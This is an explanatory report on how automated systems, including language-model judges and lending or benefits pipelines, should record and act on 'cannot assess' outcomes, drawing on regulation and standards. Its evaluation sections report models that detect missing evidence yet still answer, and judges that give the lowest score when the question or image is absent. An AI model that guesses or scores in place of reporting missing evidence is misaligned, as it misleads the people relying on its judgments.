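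The training seems to have changed how readily the model acts on what it detects, because its ability to detect missing facts stayed the same. Training on the payphone problem with the initial rate restored brought no improvement. The results also depended on model size. The smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, peaked after four steps, then declined and ended up worse than the original model with the instruction.

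### Whether models follow a stated threshold

A lender might tell a model to answer only if it is at least 75% likely to be right. Moon tested instructions of this kind on 12 versions of small open models, using short factual questions, and found that the wording affected how often the models abstained far more than the threshold did. At a threshold of 75%, the models abstained on 20% of questions. Adding a line that told them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the rate to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the abstention rate by 0.8 percentage points.

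As the threshold rose, the abstention rates of five models changed by at most 3.4 points. One of them had little room to abstain more, since it abstained on 93% of questions at the lowest threshold, but the other four abstained on 38–66%. Without the extra line, the 12 models abstained slightly less as the threshold rose. Other wording changes had much larger effects. For example, two paraphrases of the same 75% rule produced abstention rates of 35% and 10%.

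To test whether the models ignored the threshold because they did not know how likely they were to be right, Moon also showed each one its earlier answer, the probability that this answer was correct, and the threshold, and had it choose whether to give the answer. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the models averaged 0.037. Larger models may do better. The four leading models in the case study by Kalai and colleagues abstained more as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 75% and 90% they would still have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

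A program can apply the threshold instead. Moon asked each model in a fresh conversation whether its own answer was correct, converted the response into a calibrated probability, and released the answer only if that probability exceeded the threshold. The table compares this with the "I abstain" instruction.

| Threshold | Answered with the instruction | Correct | Answered with the external check | Correct |
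|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 82% | 46% | 71% |
| 75% | 9% | 84% | 17% | 82% |
| 90% | 8% | 81% | 4% | 89% |

The external check answered far more questions at the 50% threshold, where 71% accuracy was more than enough, and fewer as the threshold rose. It needs labelled examples that resemble the real questions. When Moon calibrated it on one trivia dataset and used it on a harder one about lesser-known subjects, it did worse than the instruction at the 75% threshold.

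Training a model to follow a threshold has had mixed results. Moon trained a model on thresholds of 50% and 90%, then tested it at others. At 30% it answered 17% of questions, fewer than the 31% it answered at 50%, although a lower threshold should allow more answers. A version trained on four thresholds did answer more questions at lower thresholds, with 64% answered at 30%, 27% at 50% and 5% at 75%. Both versions largely stopped abstaining when Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt. At the 75% threshold, the share of questions that the first version answered rose from 1% to more than 93%. An operator who relies on trained abstention therefore needs to test it again after even a small change to the prompt.

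These results make it less likely that stating the rule in the prompt would be enough, at least for small models. They do not refute the incentive argument, which concerns the scores that developers use to train and select models. Most of Moon's models had never been trained under such a rule.

### How the coding rule changes the result

An abstention rate depends on what researchers count as an abstention. Moon used two methods. A language model read each reply and decided whether it attempted an answer, and a program searched the first sentence for phrases such as "I don't know". For one reasoning model, the first method counted 20% of replies as abstentions and the second 1%. On 240 replies that Moon also labelled with the help of a second rater, the language model was right 97.1% of the time and the phrase search 83.8%. Many models decline without using any of the expected phrases, so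 a lender that searches for those phrases would treat most of these abstentions as answers.

Replies that combine an inability to assess with a negative judgment are harder to classify. For example, a model might write that the March payslip is missing but that the applicant probably earned less than the minimum. Kirichenko and colleagues count a reply as an abstention if it expresses uncertainty or answers only part of the question. This reply would count as one, but software that extracts decisions from replies could still pick out "less than the minimum" and reject the applicant.

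Khoeurn, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *MARO*, compared two systems that answer questions from Korean policy reports, and coded hedges separately from clean refusals and answers. Their "refusal" is an abstention in the sense used here, since it means that the policy reports lack the evidence. MARO, which combines five language-model agents, tended to hedge on unanswerable questions. The simpler system cleanly declined them, but also declined about a fifth of the answerable ones. With only two categories, MARO's apparent ability to abstain would depend almost entirely on whether the researchers counted hedges as refusals or as answers. The test had only 10 unanswerable questions, so it is better evidence for the importance of the categories than for a ranking of the systems.

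Lim and colleagues instead ask separately whether each reply abstains and whether it attempts an answer. The reply about the applicant's income would get "yes" for both, so the lender would know not to use the decision without a review.

### Models that grade other models

Developers often use a language model, called a judge, to score another model's answers. A judge can also lack the evidence it needs. Lee, Park and Im (2026), in *MM-JudgeBias*, tested 26 judges on answers to questions about images. Each judge first scored an answer from 1 to 10 with the image and question present, then scored it again with the image replaced by a black one, the question deleted, or both.

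Their measure is the fall in the score as a share of the largest possible fall:

(y − ŷ)/(y − 1)

where y is the original score and ŷ the new one. A rise counts as zero. If an answer falls from 9 to 5, the result is 4/8, or 0.5. The table gives averages for four of the judges, all of which newer models have since replaced.

| Judge | Black image | No question | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.91 | 0.28 | 0.99 |
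| Claude Opus 4.5, with reasoning | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.92 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.14 |

With no question and no image, GPT-5.1 typically lowered a score of 9 only to about 7.4, even though it had nothing to check the answer against. Gemini 3 Pro lowered nearly every score to the minimum in that test, which is the best possible result on this measure. But a score of 1 means the answer is very poor, which cannot be determined without the question or image. Gemini seems to have detected that evidence was missing, but reported it the same way as a bad answer. An "N/A" option would let a judge report missing evidence without giving the answer a low score.

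The rating format determines whether a judge can choose "cannot assess". The September 2026 tests by Rao and Callison-Burch included Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities for a fixed list of answers and writes no text. In the Choice format, Jev picks the most probable option from a list that includes "Cannot assess / not applicable". The Score format leaves that option out and returns the average level, rounded to a whole number. If Jev had no basis for a rating and gave each level from 1 to 5 a probability of 20%, the Score format would return 3, the same as for a clearly average answer.

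Jev's Score format was significantly more accurate than its Choice format on four of seven sets of rated answers and never significantly worse. With Perplexity's Decider, a similar model, each format was ahead on two sets. These results are weak evidence against offering an abstain option, as Choice does, because Rao and Callison-Burch compared the formats only on items that received a score under both. This excluded every item on which the model abstained under Choice, and the option is meant for those items.

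A second judge may not reveal the problem either. When Jev was most confident and wrong, the language models in the study repeated its error 96.0% of the time, compared with the roughly 50% expected if their errors had been independent. Agreement between judges is therefore poor evidence that an item could be assessed.

Quality scales can also reward guessing. In *Beyond Recall*, Gulaya (2026) tested whether language models could predict how 14 autobiographers would respond to various situations. Five judges scored the predictions from 1 to 5. Giving the models a profile of the person raised the average score and nearly eliminated hedging. If judges score a refusal to predict near the bottom of such a scale, some of the improvement could come from the models making more predictions. Suppose a model scores 4 on six questions and gets a 1 for each of four abstentions, an average of 2.8. If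 it guesses on those four and scores 2 each time, the average rises to 3.2, though the model has only replaced abstentions with poor answers. Reporting abstentions separately would show this change.

### A grader with a separate field for "cannot assess"

*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes software that asks a judge about each grading criterion separately. The judge replies that the answer meets the criterion, that the answer does not meet it, or that the judge cannot assess it. The developer decides how a "cannot assess" verdict affects the total, with options such as skipping the criterion or giving it zero.

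Suppose an answer has three criteria with weights of 5, 3 and 2. It meets the first and fails the second, and the judge cannot assess the third. Skipping the third criterion gives 5/8, or 0.625, and counting it as zero gives 5/10, or 0.5. With full evidence the score would be 0.5 or 0.7, so skipping it produces a score that the answer could not receive. A more informative report would give the range from 0.5 to 0.7 and state that the judge assessed 80% of the weight.

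If the judge cannot assess any of the criteria, skipping them leaves nothing to score, and Autorubric returns 0, the same score it gives an answer that fails every criterion. The individual verdicts still show the difference, but a developer who keeps only the total cannot tell the two cases apart.

A grader can separate inability to assess from negative judgment by using one field for whether an item can be assessed and another for its score. Before calling the judge model, a program checks that the question, the answer and any image are present. An ordinary file check can catch a completely black image, which several judges barely reacted to in tests by Lee and colleagues. The judge then outputs whether it can assess the item, along with a score if it can or what is missing if it cannot. The program checks this reply against fixed rules.

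| Can the judge assess the item? | Score | What the program does |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 1 to 10 | Records the score |
| No | Empty | Records "cannot assess" and the reason |
| Declined on policy grounds | Empty | Records a refusal |
| No | 1 to 10 | Treats the reply as malformed and retries |
| Yes | Empty | Treats the reply as malformed and retries |
| Unreadable | Unreadable | Treats the reply as malformed and retries |

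The fourth row matters because models can detect missing information and still answer, as Qwen3-4B did with the payphone problem. The program should not keep a score that contradicts the judge's statement. If a reply is still malformed after two retries, the program leaves the score empty, logs a fault and saves the original text. Some of these faults will be refusals written as ordinary prose, which an engineer can identify from the saved text.

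The program should retry only malformed replies. Retrying valid abstentions as well would tend to replace them with guesses. If a judge abstains on a difficult item 80% of the time, the probability that it gives a score at least once in three attempts is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%.

Suppose 1,000 answers go through this grader. The first attempt produces 880 scores, 60 abstentions, 10 refusals and 50 malformed replies. Retrying the malformed ones adds 40 scores and four abstentions, leaving six faults. The final record contains 920 scores, 64 abstentions, 10 refusals and six faults. If the scores average 7.5, the developer can report 7.5 with 92% coverage. A grader that entered zero for the other 80 would report 6.9, and the developer might try to improve answers that no judge had assessed.

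## Recording the outcome and notifying the person affected

Even when a model correctly abstains, the abstention can be lost as other programs store, average and act on its output. The letter the applicant receives depends on what those programs kept.

### How a record loses an abstention

Suppose the lender's model returns "cannot assess" for an application with a blurred payslip. The results table stores the outcome in a single numeric column that defaults to 0. The program that saves the result has no number to write, so the database enters 0. Some engineers mark these cases with an impossible value such as −1. That works only if every program that later reads the table handles −1 separately, since a rule that refuses any application scoring below 0.5 will also refuse one marked −1.

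An average can hide abstentions even when the individual files record them correctly. Suppose two branches each submit 100 applications. The model scores all of the first branch's applications, with an average of 0.60. The second branch has a dirty scanner, so the model abstains on 20 of its applications and scores the other 80, with an average of 0.65. If a report counts the abstentions as zeros, the second branch's average drops to 0.52. Managers might then tighten lending at that branch instead of cleaning the scanner.

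Software can also send the wrong notice even when the outcome is recorded correctly. Suppose a programmer wrote the lender's mailing software before the model could abstain, and it sends a refusal letter for every status except "approved". An applicant whose status is "cannot assess" would then receive a refusal letter. Safer software would list every status it can handle and stop with an error on any other.

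### A record with a separate status

The lender can avoid these errors by storing the status and the score in separate fields, and leaving the score empty unless the status is "assessed". The record also needs a reason code, a machine-readable label for why the case has its current outcome. The table shows how the application with the blurred payslip progresses.

| Field | 2 November: payslip unreadable | 10 November: clear copy arrives | 11 November: model runs |
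|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Cannot assess | Awaiting assessment | Assessed |
| Score | Empty | Empty | 0.71 |
| Reason code | INPUT_UNREADABLE | EVIDENCE_COMPLETE | SCORE_ABOVE_CUTOFF |
| Missing items | March payslip | None | None |
| Next step | Applicant uploads a new copy | Lender runs the model | Lender sends the approval |
| Deadline | 23 November | 12 November | 18 November |

On 2 November the input check cannot read the blurred payslip and fills in the first column. The mailing software then sends the applicant a notice listing the missing items and the deadline. When the new copy arrives, the system adds an entry and keeps the earlier entry, so a reviewer can later confirm that the model never scored the blurred copy.

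If the applicant had not replied by 23 November, the status would have become "closed without assessment", with the reason code NO_REPLY and still no score. The lender would not have made the loan, but the case would not have counted towards its refusal rate. If the income registry had failed to respond, the reason code would have been SOURCE_TIMEOUT, and the next step would have been for the lender to retry the query, since asking the applicant for documents would not have helped.

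The list of missing items should be complete. A program that stops checking at the first missing item sends a separate letter for each one, so an applicant who is missing three documents and has three weeks to find each could wait nine weeks for an assessment.

An applicant may challenge the outcome months later, after the lender has changed its model. *Challenging the Machine* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) recommends that governments keep enough records to rerun any automated decision about a person with the same inputs and get the same output. To do this, the lender would need to store the version of the model and of the input check with each entry.

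### Passing "unknown" through AND and OR

Most eligibility rules combine several conditions, some of which may be impossible to check. Three-valued logic handles this by adding "unknown" to true and false.

| A | B | A AND B | A OR B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | Unknown | Unknown | True |
| False | Unknown | False | Unknown |
| Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

One false condition makes an AND false, and one true condition makes an OR true, whatever the missing value turns out to be. The same results come from writing false as 0, unknown as ½ and true as 1. AND is then the smaller of the two numbers, OR is the larger, and NOT is 1 minus the number. The ½ is only a label and does not mean a 50% probability.

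Suppose the lender's rule is

approve = not bankrupt AND (income sufficient OR has a guarantor)

and the income page is unreadable. If the applicant is solvent and has a guarantor, the bracket is true and the lender can approve. Without a guarantor the bracket is unknown, so the lender should abstain. If the applicant is bankrupt, the whole rule is false and a refusal is a proper negative judgment. A program that turned every unknown into false would refuse the second applicant too, and a program that abstained whenever any value was missing would abstain on all three.

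The method is sometimes too cautious. Suppose one benefit scheme covers people with incomes below £1,500 and another covers everyone else. A claimant whose income is missing qualifies for one or the other, but unknown OR unknown gives unknown, because the logic treats the two conditions as independent even though both depend on the same figure. Trying extreme values for the income, as the lender can do with a missing payslip, gives the right answer.

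SQL, the standard database language, uses three-valued logic, which can lead to errors when programmers expect only true and false. Comparing an empty score with a number returns unknown, so searches for scores below 0.5 and for scores of 0.5 or more both omit unassessed cases, and their results add up to fewer than the total number of applications. SQL can also accept an invalid record. Suppose an engineer adds a constraint that the score must be present when the status is "assessed" and empty otherwise. For a record with a score of 0.3 and no status, the constraint evaluates to unknown, and SQL rejects only records for which it is false. The engineer therefore also has to make the status field mandatory.

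### How XACML combines decisions

XACML, an access-control language from the same committee as the ACAL draft, shows how a large system can preserve or lose an explicit "unknown". In version 3.0, published by OASIS, the component that evaluates policies returns one of the same four decisions as in ACAL: Permit, Deny, NotApplicable or Indeterminate. A missing attribute, a network error or a division by zero can produce an Indeterminate. The response may name the missing attributes, but the list can be incomplete, and supplying them does not guarantee a Permit.

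XACML matches requests to policies with the AND and OR tables above. The committee arrived at this gradually. The standard's revision history records a 2008 change that gave a failed match priority over an Indeterminate one, and in 2011 someone pointed out on the OASIS mailing list that a general rule about Indeterminate arguments conflicted with the definitions of AND and OR. Ramli, Nielson and Nielson wrote a formal definition of the language because they thought a standard written in English prose was easy to misinterpret.

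Many requests involve more than one policy, and a combining rule merges the results. Suppose the lender has two policies, one that denies anyone who is bankrupt and one that permits anyone with sufficient income. The table shows the results of applying four of XACML's combining rules to them, assuming that a failed lookup counts as Indeterminate.

| Situation | Deny-overrides (current) | Deny-overrides (legacy) | Deny-unless-permit | Permit-unless-deny |
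|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bankrupt, income too low | Deny | Deny | Deny | Deny |
| Not bankrupt, income record missing | Indeterminate | Deny | Deny | Permit |
| Income sufficient, bankruptcy register down | Indeterminate | Deny | Permit | Permit |

Only the current version of deny-overrides returns Deny for the first applicant, who received a negative judgment, and Indeterminate for the other two, whom the lender could not fully assess. It does this by tracking what an Indeterminate policy could have returned. With the bankruptcy register down, the first policy could have returned Deny but not Permit, so the software labels its result Indeterminate{D}. Since a Deny would override the other policy's Permit, the combined result stays Indeterminate.

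The legacy rule for combining policies turns any Indeterminate into Deny. OASIS keeps it for compatibility but recommends the newer rules for new systems. One of these, deny-unless-permit, is designed to guarantee a definite answer. Despite its cautious name, it approves the applicant in the third row, whose bankruptcy check never ran, because a single Permit is enough.

An operator can fail closed and still keep the reason for a refusal. XACML also defines a "deny-biased" enforcement component, which refuses access on every result except Permit. With that component and the current deny-overrides rule, the system blocks an unassessed request, but the decision log still contains "Indeterminate" and the operator can resubmit the request. With deny-unless-permit, the evaluator itself returns "Deny" in the decision field. An optional status field may still contain an error, but software that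 reads only the decision will miss it.

### Reasons for absence in FHIR

Hospitals have a related problem when they exchange records. A blank blood-pressure field may mean that nobody took a reading, that the patient refused or that the monitor failed. The organisation HL7 publishes FHIR, a standard for sharing health data that has codes for these reasons. *CodeSystem* (2019) defines 15 codes, and a working version of November 2026 still listed 15. An HL7 extension lets software attach one of the codes to any element that lacks its expected value.

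| FHIR code | Meaning | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| not-asked | The workflow did not lead to the value being known | Ask |
| asked-unknown | The source was asked but does not know | Try another source |
| asked-declined | The source declined to answer | Explain why it matters, or proceed without it |
| temp-unknown | The value may become known | Wait until a set date |
| error | A system or workflow process failed | Retry or repair |
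| not-performed | Nobody carried out the test | Arrange the test |
| not-applicable | No proper value exists | Assess without it |

The third column is an interpretation, because HL7 defines the reasons but leaves the response to the user. The codes would have been useful in the HMRC case, where "not-asked" and "asked, no reply" would describe very different families. But FHIR has no separate code for a person who never answers, so an agency would have to add one or use the general "unknown".

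An absence code also does not establish whether a system can assess the case. The code "as-text" means that the information exists only as written narrative, which a doctor could read but a program that needs a number could not. Some reasons are also sensitive. The code "masked" marks information withheld for privacy or security, and HL7 warns that using it may itself be a breach, since it can reveal that there is something to hide. XACML similarly lets the evaluator withhold information about missing attributes. An operator may therefore need to record the full reason code internally and show others a more general one.

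### Incomplete applications and refusals in US credit law

US lenders have to make this distinction in their letters to applicants. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, provides for one notice when an application is incomplete and another when the lender takes "adverse action", such as refusing the application. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau publishes these requirements for consumer loans in *§ 1002.9 Notifications*.

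| | Notice of incompleteness | Adverse action notice |
|---|---|---|
| Lender's deadline | 30 days after receiving the application | 30 days after receiving a completed application, or after refusing an incomplete one |
| Main contents | Information needed, date it is due, and a warning that the lender will otherwise stop considering the application | The action taken, and either the specific reasons or the applicant's right to request them |
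| Applicant's time | A "reasonable period" | 60 days to request reasons the lender did not include |
| If the applicant does nothing | The lender has no further duty to notify | The refusal stands |

A lender must give specific reasons for a refusal, and those reasons must match the factors it considered. Telling people that they failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. If the scoring model places someone in a grey band and a loan officer then refuses them, the reasons must come from both stages. A lender that keeps only a final score would struggle to comply.

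Under the version of the *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's Official Staff Commentary on Regulation B* that took effect on July 21, 2026, a lender may deny an application as incomplete only if it lacks enough data to decide and the applicant could supply what is missing. If the lender has enough data despite a gap, it may decide, but it must give the real reasons for a denial and cannot cite incompleteness. If it denied the bankrupt applicant with the missing income page because of the bankruptcy, it would have to give the bankruptcy as the reason.

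A failed registry lookup fits neither description well, because the applicant cannot fix it. The commentary requires lenders to use reasonable diligence in collecting the information they need, which includes requesting credit reports promptly. But when a card payment in a shop fails because the authorisation system is down, the refusal does not count as adverse action, so the customer has no right to a notice.

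These rules were still in force in December 2026. *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, by the law firm Cooley, lists three changes that took effect in July, none of which concerns notices: the end of liability for disparate impact, a narrower ban on discouraging applicants, and new limits on special-purpose credit programmes.

One weakness of the regulation is that a lender with an incomplete file may choose which of the two notices to send. NAFCU, a trade body for credit unions, observed that denying the application "clears it off the decks" and lets the applicant start again. A denied applicant at least learns that the file was incomplete, but has a refusal on record and must reapply. A lender that sends a notice of incompleteness must reconsider the application if the information arrives on time. If it then refuses, it must send an adverse action notice within 30 days,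 as Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* explains.

The CFPB's short model letter, *Sample Form C-6* (2022), has spaces for the missing information and the due date, and a sentence on what happens if nothing arrives. It would suit the applicant with the blurred payslip if the lender asked for "a readable copy of your March payslip" and not just "proof of income", which the applicant thinks they have already sent.

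### Tentative and final results in E-Verify

E-Verify, a US government system that employers use to check whether new employees may work, has a separate name for its provisional result. The system compares an employee's details with Social Security and Homeland Security records, and if they do not match, the employer receives a "tentative nonconfirmation", or mismatch. An unreported name change or a clerical error can cause one, so it does not mean that the employee lacks permission to work.

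The employer must tell the employee about the mismatch and let them decide whether to contest it. Under the standard procedure, an employee who contests it must contact the relevant agency within eight federal working days after the employer refers the case. The 1996 law that created the programme forbids employers to dismiss anyone because of a mismatch until the nonconfirmation becomes final. Unlike a loan applicant with an incomplete file, who has to wait for the loan, the employee keeps working and earning in the meantime.

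The distinction largely disappears at the next stage. A "final nonconfirmation" can mean that the government checked an employee's records and could not confirm their right to work, but it can also mean that the employee did not contest the mismatch or missed the deadline. The employer may dismiss the employee in either case.

In December 2010 the US Government Accountability Office reported that about 2.6% of the employees checked through E-Verify in fiscal year 2009 had received a mismatch. About 0.3% were later confirmed as authorised, and about 2.3%, or 189,000 people, received a final nonconfirmation. The government could not determine how many of the 189,000 had no right to work, how many had chosen not to contest the result and how many had never heard about it from their employer. In 2012 the research company Westat estimated that about 6% of final nonconfirmations went to people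 who were authorised to work. At that rate, roughly 11,000 of the 189,000 would have been authorised. The matching has changed since, so these figures are better evidence of what a combined category conceals than of E-Verify's accuracy today.

The protection during the tentative stage also depends on employers following the rules. An employee who never receives the notice cannot in practice use the eight days allowed.

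### What EU rules add

EU law focuses on access to a human. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Such a decision is allowed if a contract requires it or the person has consented, but the operator must then let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the outcome. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a restricted decision, so Article 22 would probably cover an automatic refusal over an unreadable page. Article 16 also gives people a right to have incomplete personal data completed.

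In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if a lender relies heavily on it. An agency that gives low scores to people with missing records may therefore bear some of the responsibility.

A revised Consumer Credit Directive, which member states had to apply from November 20, 2026, gives applicants further rights when a lender assesses them automatically. They can ask for an explanation and a human review, and the lender must tell them without delay if it refuses them credit. The AI Act of 2024 provides for explanations of some decisions that involve high-risk AI, although the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone the Act's main high-risk rules.

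These rights help someone who knows there is a decision to contest. Regulation B is more specific about the step before that, because it requires the lender to identify the missing information. *What goes into an explanation?*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, covers more of what an applicant would need afterwards. It advises organisations to explain what data they used and where it came from, whom to contact for a human review, how long the review will take and what the reviewer will consider.

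A notice that contains all of this can still be hard to use. Landau and colleagues recommend telling people what they must present to contest a decision, and testing the process with the kinds of people who will go through it. They note that low-income people find government decisions especially hard to contest because of paperwork, time away from work or caregiving, and the shortage of free legal help.

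### When a pending case works like a denial

Suppose a benefits agency corrects all its records so that unassessed claims no longer count as denials. It receives 1,000 claims, pays 700, refuses 100 and marks 200 as pending. Its refusal rate is 10%, but 30% of claimants have not been paid. If the pending claims have no deadline, the agency can keep its refusal rate low by never deciding them.

An indefinite wait without payment has the same immediate effect on a claimant as a refusal. It is worse in one respect, because a refusal usually comes with reasons and a right of appeal, while someone whose claim is pending may have no decision to appeal against. Back pay helps if the claim eventually succeeds, but it doesn't reverse harm the wait has already caused, such as an eviction.

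Under Regulation B, an applicant who leaves out a page could wait 75 days for a decision. The lender could take 30 days after receiving the application to write about the missing page, allow 15 days for a reply, and then take another 30 days to decide. The duty of reasonable diligence should prevent the first delay, because the commentary tells lenders to contact applicants promptly, but the duty has no fixed deadline.

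The time allowed for a reply should depend on what is missing. A new photograph of a payslip takes minutes, while a replacement birth certificate may take weeks. HMRC now gives Child Benefit claimants at least a month before it suspends payments. A US farm-loan rule, *Sec. 764.52 Processing an incomplete application* (read in an undated copy of the Code of Federal Regulations), sets shorter periods but requires two letters. The agency has 10 days to list what is missing, and the applicant has 20 days to send it. If nothing arrives, the agency sends a second notice allowing 10 more days before it withdraws the application. The second letter gives another chance to people who missed the first or, like one of HMRC's claimants, thought it was a scam.

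Agencies can reasonably object to paying people while they wait. Suppose 1,000 pending claims are worth £100 a week each, 600 of the claimants are eligible, and checking takes four weeks. Paying everyone costs £400,000, of which £160,000 goes to ineligible people. If the agency recovers half of that, it loses £80,000, plus the cost of collection. Some ineligible claimants would also have a reason to delay sending their documents. But paying nobody withholds £240,000 from 600 eligible claimants for up to four weeks.

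The US Supreme Court weighed a similar trade-off in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970). It held that a state must give welfare recipients a hearing before stopping their payments, while accepting that the state would probably never recover some of the money it paid to ineligible people during an appeal. The ruling protects people who already receive a benefit and may have arranged their lives around it. The case for paying new claimants before assessing them is weaker, and there is almost no case for doing the same with loans, because a lender needs to decide whether to lend before handing over the money.

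Who bears the cost of a delay should depend on what caused it. If a claim is waiting because the agency's own registry is down, the claimant can't speed it up or exploit the delay, so an interim payment is easier to justify. If the agency has sent two clear requests for a document that the claimant could easily supply, it has a better case for stopping payment. The agency can tell these cases apart only if the record contains a reason code and shows who has to act next.

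Faster checks reduce the conflict whichever policy the agency chooses. In the example, finishing in two weeks would halve both the £160,000 paid to ineligible people and the £240,000 withheld from eligible ones. Each pending record should have a deadline for the agency as well as the claimant. If the agency misses its deadline, the case should go to a person with the authority to decide it or order an interim payment.

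## Choosing which cases go to human reviewers

Sending a pending case to a person helps only if that person has time to assess it and can judge it better than the model. An operator therefore has to choose which cases people will read, and can pick them by the model's confidence, by reason code or at random.

### What each route can detect

Suppose a benefits agency receives 10,000 claims. The input check attaches a reason code, such as INPUT_UNREADABLE, to 300 of them. The model decides another 1,000 with low confidence and the remaining 8,700 with high confidence. Without review, 200 of the low-confidence decisions and 87 of the high-confidence ones would be wrong.

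Reviewers who read the low-confidence claims find one error in every five. They find none of the 87, because confident decisions never reach them.

Reason codes can catch problems that leave the model's confidence high, such as the blank form that the model denies with 94% confidence because few applicants qualify. They also show who should handle the case. A clerk can request a missing payslip, software can retry a failed lookup, and an experienced assessor can weigh conflicting documents. But a reason code exists only if an engineer anticipated the problem and wrote a check for it.

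Random selection can catch errors that nobody anticipated, though slowly. A 5% sample of the confident decisions contains 435 claims and about four errors, so a manager who counted errors found per hour would probably cancel it. If a faulty data feed raised the number of confident errors from 87 to 870, the errors in the random sample would rise from about four to about 44, while the other two routes might show no change. The agency can also use the sample to estimate the error rate of its automatic decisions, which it can't do from the low-confidence claims because the model is wrong about them far more often.

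The sample has to cover every kind of automatic decision, including those made by fixed rules. It may also need extra cases from small groups. If 100 of the 8,700 claims come from seasonal workers, a 5% sample will include only about five of them. The agency could instead review 50 of the seasonal workers' claims and give each one less weight when it calculates the overall error rate.

### Learning to defer

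A confidence threshold considers only how likely the model is to be wrong. Learning to defer also estimates how likely the reviewer is to be wrong. Let h(x) be the model's answer, M the reviewer's answer, Y the true answer and r the cost of a review, where an error costs 1. The system sends the case to a person when

P(M ≠ Y | x) + r < P(h(x) ≠ Y | x)

Suppose r is 0.1 and the model has a 30% chance of being wrong about each of two claims. One depends on a handwritten letter, which a reviewer would misjudge 5% of the time. Review has an expected loss of 0.15, which is below the model's 0.3, so the system defers. The other depends on how much a self-employed claimant will earn next year, which a reviewer would get wrong 35% of the time. Review has an expected loss of 0.45, so the model decides. A confidence threshold would treat the two claims the same way, because the model is equally likely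 to be wrong about each.

Engineers can train the model and the deferral rule together. Let d(x) be 1 if the system defers and 0 if it does not, and let the loss ℓ again be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The objective is to minimise

E[(1 − d(X)) × ℓ(h(X), Y) + d(X) × (ℓ(M, Y) + r)]

The first part counts the model's errors on the cases it keeps, and the second counts the reviewer's errors and the cost of the reviews. Joint training lets the model specialise in the cases it will keep.

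Madras, Pitassi and Zemel introduced the approach in *Predict Responsibly* (2018), using simulated decision-makers, some of them biased or inconsistent. The objective is hard to optimise directly, because a small change to the model usually leaves the number of errors unchanged. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, added "defer" to the model's list of possible answers and trained it with a smoother loss. When reviews are free, the loss on one case is

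−log p(y) − 1[m = y] × log p(defer)

where y is the true answer, m is the reviewer's answer and 1[m = y] is 1 if the reviewer was right and 0 otherwise. The first term rewards the model for giving a high probability to the true answer. The second rewards it for deferring on cases that the reviewer gets right. Mozannar and Sontag proved that with enough data and a flexible enough model, minimising this loss produces the best deferral rule.

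The training data must include both the true answer and the reviewer's own answer for each case. If an agency's reviewers have read only difficult claims, the agency does not know how well they would do on the rest. Collecting the answers takes a lot of time. If ten reviewers each spent five minutes on each of the same 20,000 claims, the work would take almost 17,000 hours. In *Probabilistic Learning to Defer*, Nguyen, Do and Carneiro (2025) developed a method that works when each reviewer has labelled only some of the cases and lets the operator control how much work goes to each person.

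The main weakness of learning to defer is that reviewers' accuracy changes. Suppose reviewers were wrong 5% of the time when the agency collected its data, and r is 0.05, so the system defers whenever the model's chance of error exceeds 10%. The agency then halves the time allowed for each review, and the reviewers' error rate rises to 20%. The system still defers 1,000 claims on which the model has a 15% chance of error, and the reviewers make 200 errors where the model would have made 150.

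*Expert-Agnostic Learning to Defer* (Strong, Saha and colleagues, 2025) uses a statistical model of how experts behave to address the related problem of deferring to people who did not contribute to the training data. An agency would still need recent evidence about its own staff, which it could get by including claims with known answers in their work.

The rule also assumes that either the model or the reviewer should decide. If the March payslip is missing, both can only guess. The system would choose the better guesser, and the agency would record the guess as a judgment. The agency should therefore deal with the reason codes before it applies learning to defer.

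### When abstentions exceed reviewer hours

The cost rule for choosing between approval, denial and review assumes that a reviewer is always available. Suppose the agency receives 10,000 claims a week and the model abstains on 2,000. Ten reviewers each spend 30 hours a week on claims and finish four an hour, so they complete 1,200 a week. The backlog grows by 800 claims a week and after six weeks reaches 4,800, which is four weeks of work for the reviewers.

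If the agency denies any claim that has waited four weeks, it will deny about 800 claims a week without anyone having assessed them. If half of those claimants are eligible, 400 of the denials are wrong. Reviewers still complete 1,200 claims a week, but each of those claimants waits almost four weeks.

The agency could instead lower the confidence threshold until the model abstains on only 1,200 claims. Suppose the model was wrong on 160 of the 8,000 claims it already decided and is wrong on 20% of the 800 it newly decides. Selective risk, the error rate among the claims it decides, rises from 2% to about 3.6%. Coverage also rises, from 80% to 88%, and the backlog stops growing, so the change can look like an improvement to a manager who tracks only speed.

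| Response to the backlog | Extra errors a week | Other effects |
|---|---|---|
| Deny claims after four weeks | 400 | Reviewed claimants wait almost four weeks |
| Lower the confidence threshold | 160 | The model decides 800 more claims |
| Cut reviews from 15 minutes to 9 | 100, if reviewers' error rate rises from 5% to 10% | Reviewers have less time to look for missing evidence |
| Hire seven more reviewers | None | Higher staff costs |

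In this example, a lower threshold does less harm than automatic denial. Before choosing either, the agency should check how many of the 2,000 claims need a reviewer. If 500 are missing a document and 150 need only a retry, 1,350 remain, and the weekly shortfall drops from 800 to 150. Some of the 500 may still need review once the document arrives.

The order of the queue matters too. The benefit of a review per minute is

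(expected cost of the model's decision − expected cost of the reviewer's decision) / minutes needed

A 10-minute review that lowers the expected loss from 3 to 1 reduces it by 0.2 per minute. A 30-minute review that lowers it from 4 to 1 reduces it by 0.1 per minute, so the shorter review should come first. The agency also needs to count the harm of waiting, or reviewers might never reach the long cases.

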